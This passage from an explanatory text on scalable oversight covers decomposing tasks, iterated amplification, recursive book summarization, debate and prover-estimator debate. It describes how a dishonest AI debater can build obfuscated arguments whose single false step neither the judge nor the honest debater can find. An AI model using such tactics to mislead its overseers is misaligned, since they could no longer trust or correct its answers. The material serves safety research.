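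An auditor that follows the user's words also needs the user to state the purpose. If the clinic's request didn't mention reminders, an auditor could compare the exported file with the calendar and approve the job.

### Dividing the effort

The overseer should schedule the most important checks before any step that can't be undone. At the clinic, that means testing the reminders before anyone deletes the old system, even if the sub-task list puts the deletion earlier. For the rest of the work, how much to test the whole result depends on how much effort each check takes and how much the overseer trusts the list. A new plan usually needs an end-to-end test, even if every step is routine. A plan that has worked many times in similar conditions has less insufficiency risk, so occasional tests of the whole result may be enough.

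| Situation | What to check | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The result is cheap to test and easy to undo | Test the result first, and examine the steps if it fails | Send a trial reminder to a member of staff |
| A step is irreversible | Check everything it relies on beforehand | Test the reminders before deleting the old system |
| The result appears late | Check each step as it finishes, and test a simulated or partial result early | Compare the scheduled reminders with the appointments on Friday |
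| The plan is new or relies on many assumptions | Pay for a full end-to-end test | Check every appointment after the first branch's move |
| The plan is well tried, and a full test is expensive | Use a cheap signal that responds to the likely faults, plus random full tests | Phone a few patients after each later move |
| The method matters as well as the result | Inspect the log and the permissions too | Check that no patient data left the clinic |

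## Parent tasks whose result the overseer cannot judge

The clinic's manager could find out on Monday whether the reminders were right. Suppose instead that a city council asks an AI system which of two public transit designs is better. Nobody on the council knows enough to judge the answer. Ten years of operation would show how good the chosen design was, but the council has to decide now. A long research argument poses the same problem for a reader who lacks the time or training to follow all of it.

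When the overseer cannot judge the result of the parent task, they can judge only parts of the work. Their assessment of the whole task then depends on whether getting the parts right is enough to get the result right. AI researchers study this as part of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to evaluate directly.

### Splitting a question until a person can judge the pieces

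*Factored cognition* is the idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into many small questions, with a separate helper answering each one and seeing little of the rest. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sketch a tree of questions for the transit decision. Here is a shortened version:

- Which design is better?
  - Which would be more useful?
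    - Which travellers would each design serve badly?
    - How often would each have delays?
  - Which would cost less?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - How does this project differ from them?
  - What could go wrong with each?

A person can check what a comparable tramline cost without understanding the whole proposal. Somebody still has to combine the answers to questions like this, which takes value judgements, such as how many delays the city would accept for a lower price.

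Christiano and colleagues' method, *iterated amplification*, uses such trees to train an AI model. Each round has three steps:

1. A person receives a question and asks the model several sub-questions.
2. The model answers them, and the person uses its answers to answer the original question.
3. The model learns to give the person's final answer directly, without the sub-questions.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. Beth Barnes, a researcher who has worked on these methods, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a model that imitates a person with a trained helper is in effect imitating a tree one level deeper than the helper's. If every question has three sub-questions, a tree with five levels below the top has 243 questions at the bottom,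 but nobody has to combine more than three answers at a time.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, using a program instead of a person to split the questions. In one puzzle, a table sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and a question might ask where you end up after following the table 40 times. The program splits this into following the table 20 times, then 20 more times from there. The model learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers.

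Splitting 40 steps into 20 and 20 is certain to be sufficient, so Christiano and colleagues say that these tests don't show whether people can split real tasks. Even in the puzzles, the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the sub-answers, because each combined answer depended on several sub-answers being right.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), using GPT-3, which could read only a few pages at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, repeating this until a single summary covered the book, usually after three rounds.

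People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two attempts. They judged each summary only against its direct input. At the lowest level, this input was a passage of the book, and at higher levels it was a set of the model's own summaries. This saved time, because reading and summarizing a whole book took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

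People still had to read the books to judge the final summaries. Wu and colleagues picked 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for more than 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but human-written summaries were significantly better on average. The model's whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than its work on any of the sub-tasks, so rating only the sub-tasks would have overestimated the quality of the final summaries.

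Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. A person judging a single piece cannot detect some of those errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A judge with the same passage could easily have approved that summary, and every summary above it would then have repeated the mistake.

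A parent task may also fail when every sub-task is done well. If a novel builds up resentment through small details in many chapters, each detail may be too minor for its chapter's summary. Every chapter summary is then good, but the book summary omits a central theme. Here the decomposition is insufficient, whereas in the marriage proposal example a sub-task only looked complete. Readers also complained that the model confused characters and missed the essence of many books. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

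In a small trial, sub-tasks were more useful when the model was told what they were for. Wu and colleagues gave it a question about the book at every step, and its final output contained the correct answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 of 100 for ordinary summaries. They judged the answers themselves, so the figures are rough. They also think judges might have stopped some errors from accumulating by checking the original text whenever a set of summaries was confusing.

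Models in 2026 can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method to summarize one. Later experiments on decomposition have mostly used questions with known answers. An and colleagues' results, described earlier, are encouraging for short calculations, but they don't show what happens when there are hundreds of pieces and someone has to decide which details matter.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

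An argument can also be wrong because of a single step that nobody can identify. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, say they encountered this problem in 2020 while testing *debate*, in which two debaters defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The debaters split their arguments into smaller claims and keep breaking down one disputed claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide. Barnes and Christiano hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the opponent's mistake.

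Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. An honest debater who knows which one can reach it in ten rounds by halving the argument each time. But a debater can know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. A debater who has to guess which half contains the mistake in every round will reach it only about once in 1,000 debates. Barnes and Christiano call an argument *obfuscated* when the honest debater cannot locate its mistake.

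Prime numbers make a simple example. The number 8,051 is not prime, but suppose a dishonest debater says that it is and offers three claims:

- It has no factor from 2 to 30.
- It has no factor from 31 to 60.
- It has no factor from 61 to 89.

A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. So if all three claims were true, 8,051 would be prime. The last claim is false because 8,051 = 83 × 97, which anyone with a calculator can discover. For some numbers with hundreds of digits, a quick test shows that such factors exist, but nobody has a practical way to find them. Both debaters then know that at least one claim is false, but neither knows which.

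The dishonest debater's list is sufficient. An insufficient list would stop at 60, and the judge could spot the gap without testing any factors. Searching for missing steps exposed the clinic's late bookings, but it doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, where every step is present and one false step looks just like the true ones.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect prime numbers to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about physics, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and the judge could not distinguish it from an honest one.

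The debater can choose a supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, defend that claim with another of the same kind, and continue. This doesn't require planting a particular mistake. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in 1,000, but the debater doesn't know which are false.

The judge can't reject an argument just for being long, because correct arguments can be as long as incorrect ones. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the tree written out. A dishonest critic can insist that one of those claims must be wrong. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unrealistic.

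### Spot checks

An overseer could check some steps at random instead of waiting for a debater to find the flaw. If one of 1,000 steps is false, 20 random checks have a 2% chance of finding it, even if every check is perfect. An overseer who initially thought there was a 50% chance of such a flaw should still think the chance is 49.5% after 20 checks find nothing. It would take 950 checks to find the flaw 95% of the time.

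| False steps among 1,000 | Chance that 20 checks find one | Chance that 100 checks find one | Chance that 500 checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 65% | Over 99% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling worked fairly well for the clinic because 43 of its reminders were missing or wrong. For the same reason, Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for us to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believe many important decisions don't have an argument of either kind.

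An overseer who cannot judge the result could instead check every step, but only if somebody first wrote all the steps out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation can be short in a form that an AI system can judge but far too long for the system to write out in a form that a person can judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate that an honest participant can win without finding the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, answers the question and splits its argument into claims. Another, the *estimator*, states how likely each claim is to be true and how the claims depend on one another. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes and must commit to whether the estimate is too high or too low. It splits that claim further, and the two continue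 until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

direction × (outcome − estimate).

The direction is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low and −1 if it called it too high. The outcome is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if not. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the outcome is drawn from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of claims, so an estimator whose estimates are inconsistent also loses.

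Suppose the prover claims that a huge number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one. So it gives each claim of "no factor in this range" a probability of 90% and adds that exactly one of the ten is false, which gives the prover's conclusion a probability of zero. If the prover can't locate the factor either and calls one estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero. It also misses the small reward for giving an answer that matches the estimator's initial opinion.

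This works for the honest prover only if its argument is *stable*, which means that small doubts about the claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε,

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. The statement "most studies support the drug" stays true until 50 of those 200, a quarter of them, turn out to be wrong, so ρ is 4. For the software plan with 20 sub-tasks, ρ is 20 if the parent task needs all of them, since the doubts can add up in full. For an argument with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. Every step can then be 99.9% likely while the conclusion is certainly false.

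Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d rounds:

- If the prover can answer every claim correctly and its argument is stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps its average reward below the share of questions it answers correctly, times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error.

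Together these mean that a prover gets the most reward by giving correct answers, provided the error is small compared with 1/ρ^(d+1). With three rounds, that reward is 1/256 when ρ = 4. When ρ = 20 it is only 1/160,000, so the difference between honest and dishonest provers is hard to detect in training.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The paper's upper bound on the extra computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for the ten ranges above, so the guarantee is practical only if each split has very few claims.

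The limit on what a dishonest prover can earn holds even for unstable arguments, so obfuscation should no longer make a false answer win. This improves safety, but obfuscation can still make the overseer reject a correct answer if the argument for it is unstable, and long proofs in which every step matters are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical claims in Lean, which checks both the steps and how they combine, and debate only the rest.

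The results concern average rewards over many questions, so a city council with one transit decision could not treat a single debate as proof. They also assume that the person's judgements in the last round are correct. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision includes a fix by three researchers who found the error and later joined as authors.

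It is still unknown whether the protocol works in practice. Researchers have trained language models with it on multiple-choice questions about long texts, but the training failed. They concluded that scale was not the only problem, because the models did not learn in the way the theory assumes. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods based on decomposition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out part of the UK AI Security Institute's research plans, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as something debate needs.

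### Whether judgement decomposes

Some critics doubt the whole approach because they think certain judgements can't be split into pieces. An engineer who has run transit systems for 30 years may be right that a planned junction will cause delays, but be unable to break that judgement into steps the council could check. Barnes and Christiano similarly think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could write, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify. The experts' concepts come from experience, and an argument without those concepts may be extremely long.

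The critics accept that some work splits well, as on an assembly line, and that a hundred people can do anything one person can, since they can let one of them do it all. They doubt that the group can still do so when each member does only a small part. An approach that relies on splitting every problem, and then every sub-problem, can fail because of a single one that nobody knows how to split. If 1% of sub-problems are like that, a project with 300 sub-problems has only about a 5% chance of containing none, assuming they occur independently.

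Defenders answer that people can choose to build things so that sound pieces make a sound whole, as engineers already do with very complicated systems. They don't claim that this happens automatically. Christiano and colleagues add that iterated amplification can work even if splitting the task is inefficient. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one copy, the model can learn from the group's answers and improve. Human organizations often outperform individuals even though their members have to work in parallel and deal with office politics, and copies of a model can avoid both problems.

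This reply is a fairly convincing defence of a training method. It is much less helpful to an overseer who has to decide whether a particular answer is right, because an answer can be 10% better and still be wrong. The critics' examples are limited too, because they show that people have trouble splitting many kinds of work, but not that a given transit decision is hard to split. One of the critics was much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world.

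For a particular decision, the council can at least ask how much the conclusion depends on each piece. If one design comes out 40% cheaper after 30 cost estimates, it is probably cheaper even if a few estimates are wrong. If it comes out 1% cheaper, a mistake in almost any estimate could reverse the result, so approving all 30 would be very little evidence that the design is cheaper.

The council can also try the method on decisions whose results are already known, as Wu and colleagues did when they had people read the books. It could ask the AI system to compare designs for 50 older transit projects, have people judge only the pieces, and then check the conclusions against what happened. If people approved every piece in 40 of those comparisons and the conclusion was right in 36 of the 40, the method failed in one approved case in ten. That rate would include both insufficient lists and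 false steps that looked true. It might be too low for the new decision, though, because the system may have read about how the old projects turned out.
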